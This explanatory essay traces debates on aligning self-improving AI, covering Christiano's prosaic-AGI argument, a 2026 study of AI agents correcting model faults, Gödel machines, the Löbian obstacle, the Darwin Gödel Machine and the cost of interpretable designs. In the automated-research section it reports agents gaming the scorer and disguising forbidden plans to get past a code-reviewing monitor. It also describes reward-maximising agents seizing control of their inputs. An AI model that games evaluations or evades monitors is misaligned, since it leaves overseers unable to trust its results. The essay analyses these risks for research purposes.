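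In the IEET essay, Goertzel proposed that researchers instead build early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and scientists' helpers. They would study how these systems think and how ethically they behave, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology.

The plan requires a long period in which systems are capable enough to learn from but too weak to cause a disaster. Goertzel expected such a period because he thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person. His last step is harder to defend because it assumes that people could stop if the evidence was bad, yet he says in the same essay that the race will not halt voluntarily. If nobody can pause, researchers may learn that a system is dangerous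 without being able to act on that knowledge.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2016 that the concrete design might already exist. He thought people might build "prosaic" AGI using known methods such as neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward), without any new idea about how intelligence works. If so, researchers could start at once on making such systems safe. He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, which looks cautious ten years later.

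He argued that researchers would lose little by starting before they knew the details. Suppose the right safety method depends on which of several architectures succeeds, and the most likely one has a 50% chance. A researcher who prepares for that one will do useful work half the time, so knowing the architecture in advance would at most double the value of the effort. In general, if the most likely possibility has probability *p*, advance knowledge multiplies the value by at most 1/*p*.

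Christiano didn't think known methods were already safe. Nobody knew how to use reinforcement learning to make a system carry out people's wishes rather than earn whatever reward the programmers could calculate. He thought having the finished AI to study might make research several times faster, but would not supply the missing ideas. On that point he was closer to Yudkowsky than to Goertzel.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* also records a difference in aims. Christiano wanted aligned AIs that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow abilities. Some MIRI researchers thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that such a claim is very hard to establish, because it covers every method anyone might think of. He added that if it was true, people needed to know, because they would have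 to agree not to build such systems. Yudkowsky had defended Friendly AI with much the same warning against calling a problem impossible too soon.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano described a plan to build weak agents that were not pursuing anything harmful, combine them into a more capable group that was still not pursuing anything harmful, and repeat. Yudkowsky could not see how a group of not-so-bright agents would produce powerful understanding unless they were in effect running AI code that they did not understand. Harmless parts can also form a harmful whole, as when a thousand honest clerks each perform one step of a fraud that none of them can see. Christiano said he was not assuming that a system made of aligned parts is itself aligned. He thought that misalignment results from specific pressures in how people optimise a system, and that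 his method had to avoid those pressures at every stage.

### A recent test of the empirical approach

Research on weak systems is useful only if its results carry over to strong ones. Results would not carry over for Yudkowsky's AI that makes people smile, because it behaves well only while it is weak. A good result at one model size is better evidence if it also holds at several larger sizes, and researchers can check this up to their largest model.

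Developers now use AI for alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that models already help build their successors, so the company wants to know whether they can speed up this research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten common faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

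For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct a small model with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and applied it for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a monitor read their code to enforce this.

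The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. On a test where 1 is perfect, it was

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

so a model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero. They also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

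The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap, and 82% for deception. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement held when the researchers applied their chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not generalise. This fits Yudkowsky's concession that good behaviour could survive a tournament if the tests covered a wide enough range.

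The researchers also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to suggest ideas. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

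Another of their experiments comes closer to a seed AI, because a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an audit of the model's behaviour in simulated scenarios. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

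These results are good evidence that builders can correct many faults in a network they could not have analysed in advance. They count against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's 2008 warning, that safety must be part of the design from the start. But they provide much less evidence about a system that improves itself repeatedly.

Sonnet 5 corrected a model only slightly stronger than itself (they scored 156 and 158 on an index of general ability), and it did so once. No corrected model designed a successor, so nobody learned whether a successor would inherit the corrections. The researchers did not even test whether the corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

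The agents could also work only on faults that someone already knew how to measure, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, excludes faults too rare or too new to have a test. They expect some of the harder faults to appear only when an AI works on a task for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated research is dangerous on tasks where people can't reliably judge the results.

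Finally, the researchers had to protect the scoring from the agents, just as part of Eurisko's code had to be protected from its heuristics. Even with these precautions, they found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring itself.

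### Would a careful project finish too late?

Legg's other objection to Yudkowsky was that he expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg said it would probably not finish first, so its work was unlikely to affect humanity's future.

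Vladimir Nesov replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky said that researchers must stop thinking about their rivals and time pressure to see what the problem requires. Both replies are about what a careful team should be willing to build, so Legg's prediction could still be true.

A later commenter suggested that the careful team need not finish first, because people might combine its theory of safety with someone else's AGI. That would work if safety were easy to add to a finished design, but Yudkowsky held that nobody could do this. If he was right, it mattered a great deal that another team would probably build an AGI before he did.

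In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) proposed ways to improve the odds that the systems people were likely to build would be Friendly. They thought that nobody could guarantee Friendliness and that governments were very unlikely to stop AGI. Until some achievement made AGI look imminent, they argued, nobody could define it clearly enough to ban it without also banning useful software. After that, they expected its value to be too obvious for governments to give up, and a ban that some countries ignored might hand the lead to the least careful.

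Several of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals would make a system easier to analyse. They wanted an AGI to derive its other goals from explicit top-level goals, though they admitted that it might not always follow them. They also suggested a community of AGIs that correct one another, which would work better if the AGIs could read one another's thoughts. This would be easier if their knowledge were explicit, but most AGI researchers doubted that a fully explicit system could become very capable with feasible resources. Goertzel's OpenCog used a mixture of explicit and implicit knowledge. He, too, valued designs that people could inspect, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about how inspectable a system could be without losing too much capability.

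Another proposal was to keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. This would require the AGI to have a strong built-in motivation to consult others before changing itself, but that motivation would have to survive the changes. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted AGI soon, before the world had enough technical infrastructure for less ethical groups to rush ahead by brute force. Much of that infrastructure now exists, so this reason for hurrying is now much weaker.

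*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* uses illustrative figures to argue for partial safety. It compares a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with a 40% chance of achieving a measure that offers only a 40% chance of safety. The first option gives a 10% chance of a safe outcome, and the second gives 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Since other projects would go ahead regardless, the post concludes that an imperfect measure is better than none.

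This reasoning assumes that safety comes in degrees. Yudkowsky disagreed, comparing the problem to a sheer blank wall and saying that its requirements could not be reduced even slightly. If every method short of the full solution fails, the 40% promise is really zero. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, thought it was common sense that there would be a range of outcomes, some better than others. The results on correcting trained models favour Tyler for current systems, because partial corrections made those models measurably better.

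Self-improvement could change this comparison. Suppose the first version of the AI designs a second, which designs a third, and the 40% applies separately to each. The chance that all three are safe is 0.4³, or about 6%. Multiplying this by the 40% chance of achieving the measure gives less than 3%, compared with 10% for complete safety. But the versions may not be independent. If a safe first version helps people find faults in the second, the odds could improve at each step, and the partial measure could still be the better choice.

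## Can a system that rewrites itself stay predictable?

Builders who analyse the first version of a seed AI are studying a program that will soon be replaced. If the system replaces its own code a thousand times, the properties they established for the original hold in later versions only if they are preserved through those changes. Preserving them is largely up to the system, because it chooses each replacement.

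### Vinge's principle

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge emphasised how hard it is for people to predict what a smarter agent will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, turns this into a rule. Where perfect play is impossible, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The rule covers chess but not noughts and crosses, where a person can work out the best move. (A reader's comment objects that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, but the person would be running the program very slowly rather than predicting it.)

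The outcome of a system that rewrites itself is easier to predict than its individual steps, just as Deep Blue's wins were easier to predict than its moves. People become more confident that a chess program will win as it gets stronger.

A self-improving AI meets the same limit when it designs its successor. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that if the AI could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would be no smarter than the AI itself. The AI therefore has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will see, think or do. They call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. They argue that if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on whether the original system reasoned correctly about its modifications.

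A design can be approved in this way because a proof can cover all of a system's actions without listing them. Suppose an AI manages a company's payments, and every payment has to pass through a routine that rejects any amount over £10,000. A programmer who reads the routine can prove that no payment will exceed £10,000 without knowing whom the AI will pay or why. The proof also holds for a much smarter successor, provided the routine is still there and the successor can't bypass it.

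The proof guarantees only that no payment exceeds £10,000, so the AI could still send a thousand payments of £9,999 to the wrong person. That limit is easy to prove because it refers to a single number. Proving that no payment harms the company is harder because harm depends on everything that happens afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that existing methods might prove that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that an AI general running a whole war would have far more freedom and more ways to surprise its makers.

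### Yampolskiy's stronger claim

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that it is impossible to precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if its final goals are known. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) gives the proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

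The argument is reasonable if it means that people cannot predict every decision without a machine's help. It does not rule out predicting many of them. A beginner can often see that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than random. His claim is also about actions, so it does not affect proofs about properties such as the £10,000 limit.

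In this form the claim adds little to Vinge's principle, but it is still a warning to builders who think that knowing an AI's goal is enough. They may be certain that an AI wants to cure a disease and still not know whether it will run dangerous trials to do so. To rule out those trials, they need a proof or safeguard that covers the means as well as the goal.

People who know a system only by its behaviour face a more serious limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an agent that learns that part of its environment has changed, but not exactly how. Its past behaviour then guarantees nothing about its choices in any situation, because in the worst case it could interpret the change arbitrarily. Observers may still guess well in ordinary cases, but the result favours analysable designs, whose builders can also examine how the system forms its beliefs.

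### A machine that changes only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a self-improving system that would never change itself on a guess. It begins with an ordinary program for dealing with the world and a second program that searches for proofs. The second program works from axioms about the hardware, the starting code, the environment and the value of different outcomes. The quantity to maximise is typically the expected total of future rewards,

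*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t* and *T* is the end of the machine's life.

The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now will give a higher *u* than leaving the current program in place. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

While the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps looking for a better one. Before it switches, it therefore has to prove that switching now is better than waiting, so a small improvement isn't enough by itself. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

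A builder could predict that every change such a machine makes to itself will be an improvement by the original measure. But the original measure may be wrong. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A machine could have a valid proof that taking control of those two bits was useful. Soares and Fallenstein warn that the agents that score well on this kind of reward are likely to be the ones that seize control of their inputs.

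The axioms about the hardware may also be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. Someone who assumed the board was isolated could have "proved" this impossible.

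Demanding a proof also means giving up some good changes. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some improvements because it can't prove they are improvements, and others because the proofs would take too much time or memory. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, because he thought people could not do much without a proof either. But people often adopt a change because they tried it and it worked.

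### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Another difficulty arises when the successor also relies on proofs. Suppose the payments AI may act only after proving that an action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
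2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The AI can't prove the second step of this argument, though most people would find the argument convincing. The second step implies that the axioms are consistent, because axioms that prove only true statements can't prove a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

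The AI might try to trust its axioms only on questions of safety. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out as well. It shows that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "emptying the account is safe". Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel had shown how to write in arithmetic. Call it S, and let it mean "if S is provable, then P is true". The argument then runs as follows:

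1. Suppose S is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Combining that with S, it can prove P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
2. The system trusts itself about P, so if P is provable, P is true.
3. Together, these mean that if S is provable, P is true. But that is exactly what S means, so the system has now proved S.
4. Since S is provable, P is true.

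These steps work for any statement P, so an AI that could prove its own proofs trustworthy could prove that any action was safe, including emptying the account.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post about work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, calls this the Löbian obstacle. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The problem also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences like S, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

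Because of this obstacle, the AI can't prove its successor safe by the most natural argument, even if the successor is safe. An AI that strictly required a proof would then refuse to improve itself, while a less strict one would go ahead without one. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that even before any change, the AI can't prove that its own reasoning is sound.

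Schmidhuber's machine only has to compare switching to a new program with not switching, which may make some changes easier to justify. A proof that the new program would give the same answers sooner might be enough. A successor that reasoned in new ways would be harder to justify.

### What the partial solutions give up

One way around the obstacle is to give each system stronger assumptions than its successor has. Fallenstein and Kumar did something similar in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), using HOL4, a program for checking mathematical proofs. They enabled HOL4 to go from "this statement is provable" to the statement itself. This required them to assume that a large cardinal exists, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove there is one.

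The successor can't use that assumption again to justify trusting its own successor. If an AI began with a hundred such assumptions and each generation had one fewer, the chain would end after a hundred generations. Fallenstein and Kumar extended their method so that a system could use it repeatedly, but this requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. A mathematician might accept that such a hierarchy exists, but the builders would still be relying on something that neither they nor the AI can prove.

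*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting the successor instead. If the successor may think but not act, the original system doesn't have to approve all of the successor's decisions in advance. In a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of the code off limits. That would make the builders' problem more manageable, but those parts would stop improving.

Trusting successors too easily causes a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares describe in a 2014 MIRI working paper. Suppose an AI has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will press it, so it doesn't need to. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the AI never presses the button. In the model they studied, a simple agent either made this mistake or could not justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

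Other researchers do not require certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in the successor over a limited period. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the logical obstacles also affected early attempts to combine logic with probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport are more hopeful in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löb obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties. But without certainty, small risks again add up over many rewrites.

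*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post, argues that the problem disappears if an agent can hold beliefs about its logic that aren't part of that logic. An agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe its logic is sound, so it can extend that belief to another agent's proofs. People do reason this way. But if the AI uses the belief as a premise when choosing a successor, the premise becomes part of its logic. The AI can then justify trusting successors that lack the premise, but not successors that share it.

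How much this matters in practice depends on whether real systems will rely on proofs. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They studied proofs because these were the best available formal model of how an agent might reason about a smarter one. The obstacle is therefore good evidence that a system cannot give itself a complete guarantee, but weak evidence about systems that rely on partial guarantees.

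### Testing instead of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to build something like Schmidhuber's machine, but without the proofs. Zhang and colleagues thought it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system would help. Even a tool that runs tests, which might seem certain to benefit a coding agent, may suit one setup and confuse an agent in another. Their system therefore makes the change and measures what happens.

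It started with one simple agent, which consisted of a language model and some Python code that let the model run commands and edit files. The agent could rewrite the code but not the language model. In each round, the system did the following:

1. It picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent read the logs of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code to produce a new agent.
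3. The new agent tried 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive and tried 50 more.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems in existing Python software, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. They also tried the best SWE-bench agent with language models that it had not used during the search:

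| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Full Polyglot benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The agents had learned to edit files more precisely and to make several attempts at a task, with a model choosing the best one. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues describe the cost of access to the models as significant.

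Part of the gain came from the agents getting better at improving themselves. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon slowed. The archive also mattered, because an agent's own score did not reliably predict what its descendants could do. The best agent was descended from two agents that had scored worse than their own parents, so a rule against any change that lowered the score would have ended its lineage.

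The scoring was also unreliable. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to produce such a gap, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. An agent that can solve 30.7% of such tasks will often score 6 or 7 points higher or lower on a sample of 50.

A larger sample would reduce the noise, but would not reveal anything the tasks don't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, the loop could make misalignment worse over successive generations. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, but the agents worked only on coding tasks, in a sealed-off environment with strict time limits, so this is weak evidence about agents with more freedom.

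The experiment shows that a simple first version may reveal little about later ones. Even someone who had read the original agent's code could not have predicted which features would appear or how much they would help. The builders could predict that the language model, the archive and the method of choosing parents would stay the same, because no agent could alter them. Zhang and colleagues also kept a record of every change, so people could see afterwards how each agent had come about.

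Later systems keep fewer parts fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has improved its performance in several fields.

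Each of these steps may make a system more capable, but it also removes something the builders could have relied on. Zhang and colleagues hope that future versions will retrain their own language models. They also suggest keeping one part unmodifiable, so it can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

### Improvement without a self-modifying agent

In a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler questioned whether rapid improvement needs an agent that rewrites itself. AI can automate the tasks that make up AI research, so AI technology as a whole can improve itself while the work is spread over many systems. He called the result comprehensive AI services.

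In such an arrangement, one service might propose new designs, another train them and another test them, while people decide which to use. Together, the services could become superintelligent, and they could also develop new services. Drexler contrasted this with self-improvement inside a single opaque agent.

His model avoids part of the trust problem because no system has to approve its own successor. A separate service can test the successor against a standard that people control. If the tester is wrong, people can compare it with another tester or replace it. They can also stop using one service without shutting down the others.

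But the services themselves may be opaque, and well-behaved parts can behave badly together, as Anthropic's teams of agents did. The services may also be less separate than they look. Many agents share the research work at Anthropic, for example, but they run on Claude models and may have the same faults. If developers also let the services redesign the tester, they have to decide how much to trust the new one. Drexler's proposal therefore works best while people keep the services separate and understand the tests well enough to judge them. It gives people more places to intervene, but doesn't ensure that they will.

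### What an analysable first version can pass on

A property of the first version lasts only if something enforces it in every later version. The £10,000 limit will last if the routine runs on a separate computer that the AI can't alter. It may also last if the AI checks every proposed successor and rejects any that lacks the limit. The separate computer is safer because it doesn't depend on the AI's judgement, but it suits only simple rules that won't need to change.

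For anything more complicated, the most important thing each version of the AI passes on is its standard for judging successors, including any mistakes in that standard. An analysable design has the advantage that its builders can read the standard and correct it before the first rewrite, even though they can't foresee what later versions will do.

An AI that keeps the same goal through many rewrites can still become hard to understand. Suppose it prefers faster successors, and tangled code runs slightly faster than clear code. After enough rewrites, its code will be tangled. The builders could require that people be able to understand each new version, but they would have to check this themselves, because an AI could satisfy a formal measure, such as a comment on every line, with code that nobody could follow. They would also have to reject any better design they could not understand, and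 there will probably be more of those as the AI becomes more capable.

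## How much capability does an analysable design give up?

Builders may have to give up computing power, time or performance to get an analysable design, one they can understand. In 2001 Yudkowsky forecast that a careful project would fall only slightly behind a careless one. Researchers have since measured the loss for a few kinds of system, and their results range from none to a thousandfold increase in the computing power needed.

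### The forecast of 2001

Yudkowsky expected a project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, because a general intelligence needs so much other work. If the rest took a hundred programmers ten years, Friendliness would take them at most one more. A project that skipped it would save that time, but he thought differences in funding and talent would matter far more.

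The forecast covers only the work of making a designed AI Friendly. It doesn't count any loss from giving up evolution and other blind search, because Yudkowsky thought careful design was more efficient anyway.

Yudkowsky made an exception for a world with extremely plentiful computing power. Directed evolution would then work at least as well as design, and programmers would have little left to do except make the result Friendly, which evolution would make somewhat harder. A project that "cheated" by leaving Friendliness out would finish ahead of the others. Yudkowsky thought humanity might come through this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. He gave no odds, but if each project independently had a 2% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheating would be about 18% with ten projects and 87% with a hundred.

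The exception rests on the claim that as computing power grows, people need less intelligence to create an AI but just as much to invent a workable theory of Friendliness.

### Has computing power become that plentiful?

Yudkowsky's exception applied if a single parallel computer had a thousand times the power of a human brain. A chip in 2001 performed about 10⁹ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, which is widely used for AI, performs about 10¹⁵, though of a simpler kind. Estimates of the brain's power differ by several orders of magnitude. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, about a thousand H100s meet this condition. If it performs 10¹⁷, about a hundred thousand do, which is fewer than the largest AI data centres have.

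Search did overtake design, but through gradient descent, which is far more efficient than the evolutionary search Yudkowsky had in mind. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) treated this shift as the main pattern in 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed. With a fixed amount, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But if computing power per pound doubles every two years, a researcher with the same budget can buy 32 times as much after a decade. By then, a method that turns extra computation into better performance will have overtaken one that depends on what its designers knew.

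He also thought that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them. This counts against any design whose builders write its knowledge by hand, but less against Yudkowsky's proposal, a carefully designed architecture filled with learned content. A system can also benefit from more computation without being opaque. Deep Blue relied on an enormous search, and its programmers knew exactly what it was searching for.

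They could know this because a few lines of code can define checkmate. A general AI's goal would probably have to refer to concepts in whatever form the system had learned them, because nobody can define "benefits people" that briefly. If people can't read those concepts, they can't read the goal either.

Large-scale training has therefore met much of Yudkowsky's condition. It hasn't made AI so easy to build that a lone programmer could do it by accident, which he thought might happen with enough computing power. Leading models still take large teams and a lot of money.

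A builder also can't use Sutton's history to estimate how much capability an analysable design gives up. The history covers which methods won when most effort went into making systems perform well, and few of the people involved were trying to keep their systems analysable.

### The case that the cost is a myth

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a "myth" that models must trade accuracy for interpretability.

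One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The simpler model also has fewer inputs to get wrong. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

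Understanding a model can also help people improve it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading the models and using them to find and correct problems in the data. The most accurate models they developed this way were simple ones.

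Rudin's evidence mostly concerns tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age. A single pixel or letter means very little, so a system that works with pictures or text has to discover useful combinations. Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision systems without losing accuracy. A seed AI would have to work with text and code, where nobody has a ready-made list of the features that matter. Her results show that a model can be interpretable without any loss of accuracy when people already have such a list, but they don't show that this would hold for a general intelligence.

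She also asks whether the usual comparisons are fair. Showing that a deep network from 2018 beats a decision-tree method from 1984 proves little. Belief in the trade-off has discouraged people from looking for interpretable models, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) observes that most people who use machine learning never try to build one. Any gap between opaque and analysable systems may therefore be partly due to how little work has gone into the analysable ones.

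### Training a network with most of its connections removed

The most direct measurements come from training analysable and ordinary networks on the same data. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports such a comparison for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer's weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each unit depends on thousands of others and may take part in many unrelated tasks.

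Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, their procedure kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It began with a dense network and reduced the share of weights it kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

The models learned to write Python code. To measure how understandable they were, the researchers devised 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well overall.

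The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections, so a person can follow the whole calculation. One unit detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. The model's task was to end a list with the right number of closing brackets, either one or two. The circuit averaged a signal over all the text so far to estimate how deeply the list was nested. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would write one closing bracket when the list needed two. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Advocates of analysable design want this kind of knowledge, though this example is on a tiny scale. The researchers studied only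 three circuits closely, chose them because they looked simple, and needed about a day's work for each.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difficulty lies in the hardware, because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On an H100, the circuits that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A network whose few remaining weights are scattered at random can't make good use of the fast circuits. Better software and training methods could reduce the waste, but Gao and colleagues doubt that such networks will ever match dense ones in efficiency or reach the capabilities of the best models.

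Their results on scale are more encouraging. When they made a model wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became both more capable and easier to understand. The connections were spread over more units, so each unit had fewer. The trade-off between capability and interpretability therefore becomes less severe as networks grow. But the researchers had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the largest language models have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year later, still lists both this limit and the extra computing as unsolved problems.

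Gao and colleagues suggest a less demanding use for the method. Developers could keep a dense model and train a sparse one alongside it, with translators between the two, to explain only the behaviour they care about most, such as deception. In an early test, the researchers altered the unit in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

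Using a sparse model to explain a dense one would leave the dense model's abilities intact, but Rudin's main objection to explaining opaque systems still applies. An explanation that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and one that matched it perfectly could replace it. The sparse model might also miss the behaviour the developers were looking for.

### A cheaper design from 2026

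Even in a sparse network, people can explain only a minority of the weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to meet this standard on text that wasn't used to write it.

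In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a short, reliable rule for when they matter, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This is a large improvement, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still had no such rule. The rules also don't explain what a weight contributes to the calculation.

A different design gives up much less capability. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) left the weights dense and restricted the signals that pass through the network. At each layer, their model rewrites part of its internal state as a short list of active features, chosen from a very large fixed dictionary. The next block of the network can use only what is on the list. Storing such a dictionary for every layer would take too much memory, so the chip calculates each entry from its index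 number as needed.

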